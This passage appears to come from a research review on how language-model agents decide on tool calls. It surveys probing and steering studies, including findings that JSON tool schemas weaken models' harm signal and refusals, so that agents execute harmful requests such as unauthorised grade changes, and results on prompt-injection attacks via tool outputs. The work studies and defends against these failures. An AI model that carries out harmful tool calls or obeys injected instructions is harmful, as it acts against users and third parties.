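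### Whether to call a tool at all

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between a tool call and prose most directly in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They gave five open-weight models a search engine, a calculator and Python, with a system prompt that allowed tool use but didn't require it. For a few thousand questions, they recorded the probability that each model would begin its reply with the marker that opens a tool call. They then computed a difference-in-means direction at the decision token between the questions with the highest and lowest probabilities.

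Steering along this direction changed how often the models called tools. Qwen3-4B normally called a tool on 7% of questions, but on 82% when the researchers added twice the direction at every token. The other four models reached 100%, and subtracting the same amount brought all five to zero. Qwen3-4B still mostly picked suitable tools, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic questions went to the calculator. Stronger steering produced malformed calls, and at high strengths two models named tools that didn't exist.

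The direction also worked for six tools not used to compute it, including email and unit conversion. Subtracting it lowered the log-probability of the tool-call marker by at least 20 for each tool, and a drop of 20 divides the probability by nearly 500 million. In Qwen3-4B, steering had little effect in the first few layers and the largest effect in layers 21 to 24 of 36.

This is good evidence that the decision to call a tool can be steered. It is weaker evidence of why a model calls one, because Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by the marker's probability. The direction could reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer, or just a type of question that usually came with a tool call in training.

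Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked at whether a model needs the tool. They had each of six models answer 2,250 test tasks without tools and counted a tool as necessary wherever the model failed. The tasks ranged from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states) used the state at the last input token to predict whether a tool was necessary, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

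The models didn't act accordingly. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models represent when they need a tool but fail to use this information. The probe may instead be detecting visible signs of difficulty, such as long numbers. That explanation is less likely because the probe also worked within each difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96. It is still possible, though, because some kinds of task are harder than others at every level.

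To reduce unnecessary tool calls, Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. This changes the text, not the internal state, so it doesn't show that the signal the probe found affects the model's decision.

Their experiments also produced a mismatch between the models' text and their tool calls when no harm was involved. When told to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models often announced a call and then failed to make a valid one. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% in the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% in the 70B model. A contradiction between a model's text and its calls is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a fault specific to safety training.

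### Which tool to call

The most detailed study of tool choice is *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026). Its main steering experiments cover eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the synthetic tests, the prompt ends with the opening of a JSON call, so the model's next output is a tool's name. These tests therefore examine which tool the model chooses, but not whether it chooses to call a tool or write prose.

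Wu and colleagues compute a "tool vector" for each tool by averaging the model's state at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They predict the tool for a new request by picking the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's state. To steer the model from one tool to another, they add a multiple of the difference between the two tools' vectors.

Suppose `get_grade` has the vector (4, 1) and `book_room` has (1, 4). A request with the state (3, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the first and 0.74 with the second, so the predicted tool is `get_grade`. The steering direction towards `book_room` is (−3, 3). Adding 0.7 times this direction to the state gives (0.9, 4.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with `get_grade` and almost exactly 1 with `book_room`.

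On Gemma 3 4B, this method picked the right tool for 29 of 30 new requests in one illustration. With ten similar tools from the MetaTool benchmark, accuracy ranged from 43% to 77% across three models, compared with 10% for guessing. However, a separate sentence encoder (a model that converts text into a vector) scored 75% from the request alone, higher than two of the three models. High accuracy may therefore mean only that the model's internal state reflects the topic of the request. In a stronger test on airline tasks, where all the tools share one topic, a probe still predicted the next call better than the controls did.

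With 15 synthetic tools, there are 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Steering at the last layer made the model name the target in 56% to 78% of these pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched the choice of tool in at most three pairs.

The highest possible switch rate was well below 100%, because steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the tool's name, and four of the names begin with "get". None of the 12 pairs within that group could switch. From each of the other 11 tools, steering could reach only one of the four "get" tools, which rules out another 33 pairs. That leaves 165 pairs, and steering switched 72% to 99% of them across the eight models.

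Steering at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the target tool's name. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the difference between tool vectors with an output direction built from the weights that convert the final state into scores for the tools' names. The output direction worked at least as well at the last layer, but the difference between tool vectors switched more pairs in the middle layers in all three models they examined closely. They then removed the part of this difference that lay along any tool's output direction and restored its original length. At the most favourable middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred, but at the last layer at most two of 210 pairs switched. They chose those middle layers using the same requests they evaluated, though the advantage over the output direction also held on different requests.

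They also used patching to check whether the model's own states differ along the steering direction. Copying the full difference between two requests from one run into another closed at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' scores at 29 layers across five models. At those layers, copying only the part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of the full effect. So the direction captures only part of how these models choose a tool.

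The method is much less precise with similar tools. Steering never switched the model between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are almost parallel. On real interfaces from ToolBench, steering made the model choose the exact target in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It often led to a tool from the right group, such as finance, but not the right tool. In a trial on 20 airline tasks, replacing the model's call with the tool predicted from its state changed the success rate by −30 to +5 points.

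### Detecting wrong calls

A model is more likely to make a wrong call when a request is about equally close to two tool vectors. Wu and colleagues used the gap between the two highest cosines to rank calls by risk of error. The AUROC was 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, although each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

A model's internal state after it finishes a call can also show that the call contains an error. Suppose a lecturer asks the assistant to correct a student's grade to B and the model writes a valid call with "C", so the format doesn't reveal the error. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of finished calls from 18 models, and excluded models with poor accuracy from the main analysis. For most of the remaining models, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80, and AUROCs were about 0.06 higher for the larger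 models than for those with around eight billion parameters. Probes trained on some kinds of error, such as wrong values, also detected others, such as invented tool names, with AUROCs above 0.75 in many models.

Software could use such a probe to stop a call before executing it. But the probe relies on the whole call, so it provides little information about the decision token. The test sets were also small, with about 225 calls each. Fewer than about 45 calls in each set were wrong, because the analysis included only models with more than 80% accuracy.

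In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) read the hidden state earlier, at the last prompt token. They trained probes to detect wrong tool calls on ordinary runs of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, then tested them on new tasks with and without attacks. Without attacks, AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.70 across the three models. Under an attack called system override, it fell to 0.431 for Qwen2.5-14B, so the probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. The entropy of the tool-call tokens, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing the call, still gave an AUROC of 0.758 under that attack.

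The model's probe failed only under that attack, scoring 0.70 and 0.73 under the other two, about the same as with no attack. No other difference between a probe and a simpler measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison also favours entropy because it uses the finished call. Still, a probe that works under its training conditions can fail badly under others, and a harm direction fitted in conversation may do the same in the tool setting.

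### When matching fields trigger a call

A model may also call a tool because the details in the request fit the tool's fields. Suppose a student asks for a library study room on Friday at three, but the only tool books the sports hall and takes a day and a time. The model should answer that it can't book the library room. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, use the term "structural alignment bias" for the tendency to call the tool anyway.

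Researchers built 5,050 cases in which the tool cannot do what the user wants, but every detail of the request fits one of the tool's fields. For comparison, they also paired requests with random tools. A case counted as an error if the tool-call marker was the most likely first token. In the five models they tested, the error rate was at most 0.16% with random tools and between 10.5% and 41.9% with matching fields. It rose to as much as 90.4% when they added four more details with matching fields.

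To check that the fields caused the errors, Liu and colleagues replaced a single field with one that didn't fit. Errors fell by 58% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool, a Llama model fine-tuned for tool use. So the fields of a schema can themselves prompt a call. If this extends to harmful requests, a student who names the course and the new grade makes a call to `change_grade` more likely, whether or not the lecturer has approved.

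Liu and colleagues then looked for the attention links responsible. They estimated how much each link raised or lowered the score for calling a tool relative to the score for declining. One set of links raised this relative score when the fields matched, and another lowered it when the tool didn't suit the user's goal. Weakening the first set and strengthening the second greatly reduced errors on tools that hadn't been used to find the links. The table gives error rates in per cent, including those for the alternative remedy of instructing the model to decline unsuitable tools.

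| Model | Unchanged: matching fields | Unchanged: four more fields | Instruction: matching fields | Instruction: four more fields | Links adjusted: matching fields | Links adjusted: four more fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38 | 90 | 27 | 76 | 8 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 82 | 20 | 66 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41 | 91 | 24 | 66 | 6 | 21 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38 | 68 | 39 | 68 | 3 | 11 |
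| Watt-Tool-8B | 9 | 40 | 9 | 38 | 3 | 13 |

On a separate benchmark of ordinary tool use, the adjustment changed accuracy by no more than four points in any model, so it did not simply stop the models from calling tools.

### Shared or separate machinery

The two sets of links that Liu and colleagues describe as competing pathways represent reasons for and against a tool call. Both sets affect the same score, the call's advantage over declining, and they lie in similar layers. The researchers did not find separate pathways for writing calls and writing prose.

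The call direction reported by Chen and colleagues also doesn't establish whether different components produce tool calls and prose. Any model divides its probability between the tool-call marker and ordinary words, so raising one lowers the other even if the same components produce both. Their results do separate whether to call a tool from which tool to call, but both decisions are part of tool use.

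Wu and colleagues replaced the output of single components with the output the same component produced for a request that needed a different tool. In Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads in the middle of the network had the largest effects on the tool's score, while in Qwen 3 4B the effects were smaller and more evenly spread. *Before Retrieval Begins* cites another causal analysis of function calling, *Digging into the Internal* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), among work that locates the components involved. Components that matter for tool calls may also matter for other outputs. The two heads in Gemma, for example, might help to pick out a relevant word from the prompt in any kind of answer.

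Wu and colleagues found that tool vectors from a base model (one without instruction tuning) kept most of their accuracy at identifying the right tool when used at middle layers of the tuned version. Vectors from the tuned version also worked in the base model. This suggests that the two versions share at least part of the representation, and that this part doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

For harmless requests, the evidence supports the claim that tool choice can be decoded and, in the models tested, steered, but it doesn't establish that tool calls and prose rely on separate components. A direct test would disable the components that matter most for calls and check whether the model can still answer the same questions in prose, then do the reverse. For harmful requests, *Before Retrieval Begins* computes a direction from the calls that models made and those they withheld. Comparing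 that direction with the one for harmless calls in the same model would show whether the two decisions lie along a common axis.

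## Tool definitions written as JSON schemas or as plain text

When a model moves from conversation to tool use, its input usually gains a description of its role, instructions for calling tools, and the tool definitions. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) added these parts one at a time and measured how well a harm direction derived from conversation still separated harmful requests from benign ones. They attribute most of the loss of separation to the JSON format of the tool definitions rather than to what the tools do. If they are right, an assistant might be more likely to object to an improper grade change when its input describes `change_grade` in plain text instead of JSON.

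### Adding the parts of a tool prompt

The requests come from ToolSafety, which *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes as a set of 15,569 conversations with JSON tool schemas in the system prompt. Pan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a benign version of each of 400 harmful requests, with as few changes as possible, then checked every rewrite by hand. In the student's request, for example, "The lecturer hasn't approved it" might become "The lecturer has approved it". Because the two requests in a pair share a scenario and a set of tools, a direction that separates them is less likely to reflect their topic. The researchers used 280 pairs to compute the direction and the other 120 to test it.

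They call the result a refusal direction, but by this report's definitions it is a harm direction, computed at the decision token in conversation. They could probably have computed a strict refusal direction for Llama 3.1 8B too, because the model refused only 58% of the harmful requests in conversation. It refused 3% with the full tool prompt.

The table shows the AUROC of the conversational direction as the prompt grows. The second, third and fourth rows each add to the prompt used in the row above.

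| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Conversation with long padding | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The schemas cause the largest drop in every model. Pan and colleagues put the average at 0.136, but that figure covers the whole drop from conversation to the full prompt, including the part due to the instructions. Adding the schemas after the instructions causes an average drop of 0.099, nearly three quarters of the total. Because the schemas were added last, their effect might depend on the instructions already in the prompt. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusals fall once tools are visible, even without an instruction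 to use them.

Schemas also make the input longer, and length can change refusal by itself. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (*When Refusals Fail*, 2025) padded tasks for models with tools to as many as 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%. To control for length, Pan and colleagues padded the conversational input with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the full tool prompt. AUROC fell by only 0.011 to 0.034, so length explains little of the drop. However, the padding was all prose. Padding with JSON that contains no tools, such as a list of weather readings, would have shown whether structured text alone has the same effect.

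A lower AUROC can mean that the harm signal has weakened or that it now lies along a different direction. On Llama, a direction computed from tool prompts had an AUROC of 0.834 on other tool prompts, compared with 0.740 for the conversational direction, so recomputing the direction recovered half of the loss. Pan and colleagues kept the conversational direction fixed so that they could compare all the inputs on the same scale. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from their AUROCs whether the signal weakened or changed direction.

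### The same tool in two formats

Here is a possible schema for the grade tool:

```json
{"name": "change_grade",
 "description": "Change a student's recorded grade.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "student_id": {"type": "string", "description": "the student's ID"},
     "course": {"type": "string", "description": "the course code"},
     "new_grade": {"type": "string", "description": "the grade to record"}},
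   "required": ["student_id", "course", "new_grade"]}}
```

Flattened in the way Pan and colleagues describe, it becomes:

```text
change_grade(student_id, course, new_grade)
- Change a student's recorded grade.
- student_id: the student's ID
- course: the course code
- new_grade: the grade to record
```

The flattened text keeps the function's name, purpose and the meaning of its arguments, but drops the brackets, nesting, types and list of required fields.

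Pan and colleagues also tried the opposite change, keeping the schema but removing its meaning. They replaced the words in names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length, so `change_grade` might become `brolve_tasp`. The schema still showed a function with three text arguments, but not what the function did.

| Tool definitions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
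|---|---|---|---|
| None (role and instructions only) | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Original schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Flattened text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Flattening the tool definitions into plain text restored most of the separation, bringing the AUROCs within 0.02 of those with no definitions. The nonsense words changed AUROC by between −0.016 and +0.036. With 120 requests of each kind, the standard error of a single AUROC in this range is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so these changes could easily be noise.

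The harm signal stayed weak even when the tool's fields had nonsense names, which "Statistics 201" doesn't match. This is the most informative result in the paper because it suggests that matches between a request's details and a tool's fields don't explain the weak signal. That explanation was plausible because Liu and colleagues had found that models call unsuitable tools when such matches occur.

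However, Pan and colleagues report only three of the four combinations of format and meaning, leaving out nonsense words in flattened text. Strange words might lower AUROC by themselves and cancel a gain from removing the tools' meaning. If flattened nonsense scored about as well as flattened English, that would rule this out.

They also report only AUROCs for the altered definitions, not refusal rates. The obvious behavioural test would be to give Llama the flattened definitions, let it either refuse or call a tool, and measure how far its refusal rate rises above 3%.

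### The schema direction

To study the effect of the format inside the model, Pan and colleagues ran each request twice, once with schemas and once with flattened text, and averaged the change in the internal state:

$$R_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c}\left[h_{\text{schema}}(x) - h_{\text{text}}(x)\right].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the state at the decision token for request $x$ at a given layer, and $D_c$ is either the set of harmful requests or the set of benign ones. They call $R_c$ the schema direction and compute one for each set.

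On Llama, the schema direction for harmful requests had a negative cosine with the conversational harm direction at every layer, so switching from text to schemas moved harmful requests towards the benign side. For benign requests, the cosine was negative in the earlier layers and positive in the later ones.

Suppose that in a late layer the harmful requests have an average projection of 5 with flattened text and 3 with schemas, while the benign ones have 1 and 1.5. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 4 to 1.5, and that loss of 2.5 is the difference between the two movements, −2 for harmful requests and +0.5 for benign ones. The cosines and the lower AUROC therefore largely reflect the same change. The cosines also show that the harmful requests moved down, which the AUROC alone could not show, because the gap would also have shrunk if only the benign ones had moved up.

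Negative cosines at every layer may also look like stronger evidence than they are, because layers only add updates to the state, so a shift in an early layer tends to persist. Pan and colleagues compared the cosines with those of random directions, but a large change in a model's state usually has some component along almost any direction in which its states vary. Rodríguez and colleagues checked the whole shift from conversation to tool use more strictly, measuring it along 400 random directions, scaled by how much the states vary along each one. The shift along the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles in their eight models, so it was unremarkable. That doesn't contradict the result for schemas, which compares two tool prompts, but the schema direction needs the same check.

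Pan and colleagues then looked at the state of the first token Llama generated. Harmful requests had clearly higher projections than benign ones with flattened text, especially in later layers, but the difference was much smaller with schemas. They take this as a sign that the refusal signal remains suppressed once generation begins. However, the state at a generated token also reflects which token it is. If Llama usually opens a tool call with schemas and writes "I" with flattened text, the projections could differ because the model has already chosen between calling a tool and answering in prose.

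### Steering against the format

To test for a causal effect, Pan and colleagues left the schemas in the input and subtracted the unit-length schema direction for harmful requests from Llama's state at every step of generation. They did this at the layer where the conversational direction best separated harmful from benign requests. They counted valid harmful tool calls as harmful execution, and malformed or uninterpretable outputs that weren't refusals as invalid.

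| Steering strength | Harmful execution (%) | Refusal (%) | Invalid output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At strength 4, the intervention turned many harmful calls into refusals. At strength 8, hardly any harmful calls remained, but mostly because the model no longer produced usable output. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests a sample of 40 requests. If so, refusals rose from 2 to 19, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

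It is less clear that steering changed the format's effect on refusal specifically, because Pan and colleagues report no control with a random direction of the same length. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusal by rotating internal states within a plane, includes such a control, and a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. A random direction would probably have had little effect here too, but this needs testing because 7.5% of outputs were already invalid at the most useful steering strength.

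The lack of benign requests is a more important omission. The schema direction may partly encode that tools are available to call. If so, subtracting it would discourage all tool calls, much as subtracting the call direction did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Llama would fall back on prose, where it refuses more often. The results only partly fit this explanation. At strength 4, 55% of the requests no longer led to a harmful call, and Llama refused 86% of those, well above its 58% refusal rate in conversation. But steering may have stopped calls mainly on the most blatant requests, which Llama would also have refused in conversation.

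To test whether the direction is specific to refusal, one can steer on the benign half of the pairs and check whether Llama still makes the calls it should. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tests its refusal vectors on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If steering stopped a lecturer's authorised grade correction as often as the student's request, the direction would control tool use rather than refusal in particular.

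The negative cosine creates a further ambiguity, because subtracting a vector that points partly away from the harm direction adds some of the harm direction. With a cosine of −0.2, subtracting four units raises the projection onto the harm direction by 0.8. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted how much the vector weakened safety. So the schema direction may work here only because it contains some ordinary refusal steering. That would fit Pan and colleagues' account, in which schemas lower this same signal, but it would also mean that many other vectors with a similar cosine could produce the same result. Steering with only the part of the schema direction orthogonal to the harm direction would show whether the format matters in any other way.

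### Judging in text and acting with schemas

Pan and colleagues turned their finding into a safeguard called SafeKeep, which needs no access to the model's internal states. Before the agent acts, the same model receives the request, the agent's instructions and the flattened tool definitions, and must answer YES if carrying out the request would be unsafe and NO otherwise. If it answers NO, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its original schemas. If it answers YES, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal, which the model continues.

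An extra safety check might help whatever the format of the tool definitions, so Pan and colleagues also built SafeJudge, which follows the same two steps but keeps the schemas during the judgement. They tested both methods on 176 harmful and 176 benign requests from the AgentHarm benchmark. The harmful requests are 44 tasks in four variants each, so they provide fewer than 176 independent cases.

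The benign columns in the table are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that refusing is the correct response to a harmful request. Accuracy covers equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, so the share of benign requests handled correctly is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate. For GPT-5.4 mini with SafeJudge, this gives 2 × 61.6 − 66.4 = 56.8%.

| Model | Harmful refused: no safeguard (%) | Harmful refused: SafeJudge (%) | Harmful refused: SafeKeep (%) | Benign correct: SafeJudge (%) | Benign correct: SafeKeep (%) |
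|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 57 | 87 |
| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 85 | 89 |

The average refusal rate was 70.6% with SafeKeep and 45.0% with SafeJudge, but Llama accounts for most of the difference. The average for the two proprietary models, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, was the same with either method, because Gemini's refusal rate was nine points higher with flattened text and GPT-5.4 mini's was nine points lower.

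GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests with SafeJudge, but it also mishandled over 40% of the benign ones, so its result doesn't favour schemas. Flattened text helped it tell the two apart, and accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher with SafeKeep than with SafeJudge in all four models. The evidence that format affects safety judgements is therefore fairly broad, but the evidence that schemas suppress refusal is narrower, since they apparently made GPT-5.4 mini too suspicious.

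Llama's 6.2% with SafeJudge is so low that poor judgement may not be the only cause. A model that tends to call a tool whenever its prompt contains a schema might have emitted a call instead of the judge's YES or NO. Pan and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how SafeJudge treats such an answer.

They also tested the safeguards on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks in which the user's request is harmless but the data returned by a tool contains malicious instructions. In the basic version, the average attack success rate was 26.5% without a safeguard, 19.1% with SafeJudge and 2.3% with SafeKeep. When the injected text also ordered the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the rates were 24.7%, 22.2% and 2.7%. These rates don't measure whether the agent completed the user's task. Pan and colleagues measure capability by the share of valid outputs, and a well-formed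 refusal would presumably count as valid, so an agent that refused everything could score perfectly on both measures.

Format had a smaller effect in another safety task. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter meant to stop coding agents from leaking data, was 6.1 percentage points more accurate with its policy in prose than with the same policy in JSON. The JSON version raised fewer false alarms (1.3% against 3.0%), so its lower accuracy came from missing more violations. The JSON contained rules rather than tool definitions, which suggests that part of the effect may come from structured text in general.

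### What flattening removes, and where the effect might come from

Types and required-field markers carry some meaning, although Pan and colleagues treat flattening as a change of format that preserves meaning. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), researchers gave models pairs of tools that differed in details such as a parameter's name or an extra field for copying someone into an email. They concluded that models use such details to judge whether a tool fits the request, as well as to fill in the arguments afterwards. *K2-Horizon* reports that early versions of its converter lost or distorted parts of the JSON definitions, and that fixing this raised accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 74.65% to 76.98%.

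Flattening can also add information. In Pan and colleagues' example, the JSON for a weather tool gives only a type for each argument, while the flattened version explains that `city` is "the target city". The example may be simplified, but if the real conversions also added descriptions, the flattened text would contain more plain English about the tool than the schema did. A fairer test would keep every detail and change only the notation, for example by writing "new_grade: text, required, the grade to record".

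The direction and steering results all come from Llama 3.1 8B, which may be unusually sensitive to schemas. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) rewrites the same tools in different schema forms and counts cases in which a model picks the right action but writes the call in the wrong form. With one change to the schemas, these errors accounted for almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's loss in performance. Two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 4 12B made almost no such errors with any of the schema forms. Newer models' refusals might well depend less on the format too, though fewer formatting errors don't guarantee this.

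Pan and colleagues suggest that schemas could weaken refusal because tool-use training repeatedly pairs them with actions, until a schema becomes a cue to act. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility. One of the three papers they cite for it, by Hadeliya and colleagues, varies context length and doesn't examine training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives indirect support. It reports that models fine-tuned on harmless-looking agent tasks became more willing to carry out harmful ones, but it doesn't show that the schemas in those tasks were responsible. Rodríguez and colleagues say their own experiments can't determine which stage of training produces the difference between conversation and tool use.

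K2-Horizon would be a good model for testing the conjecture. In the training stage that introduced these formats, 40% of its tool definitions were in Markdown and 40% in XML, which leaves about 20% for JSON. If a format becomes a cue to act because training pairs it with tool calls, Markdown definitions should weaken K2-Horizon's harm signal at least as much as JSON definitions do. If JSON still weakened the signal more, the cause would more likely be the notation itself, or something the model learned about JSON before it was trained on tool use.

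## Recognising harm and refusing it in conversation and in tool use

Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven tested whether models that make harmful tool calls miss the harm or recognise it and act anyway. They gave eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful requests, moving from conversation to tool use in steps. They recorded where refusals dropped and compared the models' internal states at the first and last steps.

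### Five versions of each request

The requests are AgentHarm's public test tasks, without the variants that hint at a tool. Each request has five versions:

- In the reference version, the system prompt describes a helpful assistant, the input contains no tools, and a closing sentence asks for an answer in prose.
- Agentic framing changes the system prompt to describe an autonomous assistant that should act by calling its tools, but the input still contains none.
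- The "tools visible" version adds schemas for seven general tools, such as one for sending email, and for the functions the task needs. The system prompt doesn't tell the model to call them, and the closing sentence still asks for prose.
- The "calls encouraged" version is the same, except that the system prompt again tells the model to act by calling tools.
- In the tool action version, the closing sentence also tells the model to carry out the request by calling tools.

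The agentic system prompts tell the model to use its own judgement about which requests to carry out, so it always has permission to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, for six of the models. Each figure averages over three wordings of the closing sentence, with eight sampled answers for each.

| Model | Reference | Agentic framing | Tools visible | Calls encouraged | Tool action |
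|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less often in the tool action version than in the reference version, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94% of the requests in conversation, but in tool use Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%. Among these models, a high refusal rate in conversation poorly predicted the refusal rate in tool use.

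Much of the drop appeared as soon as the models could see the tools, even though the closing sentence still asked for prose. The tools-visible version accounted for 23% to 62% of the full drop, and the calls-encouraged version for 35% to 88%. By then, Llama 3.1 70B had lost 25 of the 28 points it would lose in total. Qwen3 32B's largest fall, from 73% to 30%, came only with the explicit instruction to call tools.

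The size of the drop is uncertain because the scoring differs between the two settings. Without tools, a language model trained as a safety judge decided whether each answer was a refusal, and answers that only mentioned missing tools didn't count as refusals. With tools, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model called a function the task needs, and they appear to count everything else as a refusal. That would include a harmful answer in prose, which the model is asked for in the two intermediate versions, so true refusals in those versions may be rarer than the table suggests.

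The conversational scoring may err in the opposite direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote AgentHarm's benign tasks so that models would seldom refuse them, but adding up the published answer categories in the same way gives conversational refusal rates of 23% to 61% on them. Some refusals of harmful requests presumably had little to do with harm either. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals gave no reason. The published categories don't cover the tool setting, so they can't show how much of the drop is specific to harmful requests.

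Agentic framing without tools changed refusals by at most about eight points, and most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the system prompt alone has no consistent effect. This is a weak test, because most models already refused over 90% of the requests and the prompt mentioned tools that weren't there, which gave them another reason to decline. Llama 3.1 70B's refusals of benign tasks rose from about 25% to 66% under this framing. Comparing the two intermediate versions is a better test, because both contain the same tools. Encouraging tool calls lowered refusals in every model, by 2 to 16 points. The agent's instructions therefore matter when tools are available, though in seven of the eight models refusals dropped more between the reference and the tools visible version.

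Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell the most, from 94% to 10%, but this drop has another possible cause. Meta warns developers that the model can't reliably hold a conversation when its input contains tool definitions, and advises removing tool instructions for ordinary chat. The model may have called tools on many harmful requests simply because they were available. When Rodríguez and colleagues let the models work over several turns with AgentHarm's own tools, Llama 3.1 8B refused 32% of the tasks, against 7.5% in a single turn. The other models' rates rose or fell by about seven percentage points at most. Llama 3.1 8B's drop is therefore a poor basis for general claims. But Meta recommends the 70B model for combining conversation and tools, and that model's refusal rate still fell by 28 points.

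### A harm signal that carries over

To look for recognition of harm, Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from the conversational setting and another from the tool setting, both at the decision token in the deepest layer they examined. They then scored the requests in each setting with both directions. A direction "transfers" if it separates harmful from benign requests in the setting it didn't come from.

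| Model | Cosine between the directions | Tool requests, tool direction (AUROC) | Tool requests, conversational direction (AUROC) | Conversational requests, tool direction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.868 | 0.896 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.892 | 0.809 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.940 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.917 |
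| Gemma 4 12B | 0.25 | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.892 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.732 |

The transferred directions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.94, so the models' states still carried information about harmfulness in the tool setting. Combining both directions changed the AUROC on tool requests by at most 0.02 compared with the better one alone. Llama 3.1 8B called a target function for about 90% of the harmful requests, so its direction in the tool setting can't just reflect a decision to refuse.

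The direction may reflect vocabulary as well as harm, because AgentHarm's benign tasks share a topic with the harmful ones but not their wording. Pan and colleagues used pairs that differ by only a few words and found a lower AUROC for the conversational direction in Llama 3.1 8B with schemas in the prompt (0.740, against 0.809 here).

The cross-validation may also be less strict than it looks. In the published examples, two versions of the same task (a blog post accusing an invented company of spying) have different request numbers. If the researchers split the data by request number, versions of the same task could appear in both the data used to find a direction and the data used to test it. That would make both the AUROCs and the noise ceilings for the cosines somewhat too high.

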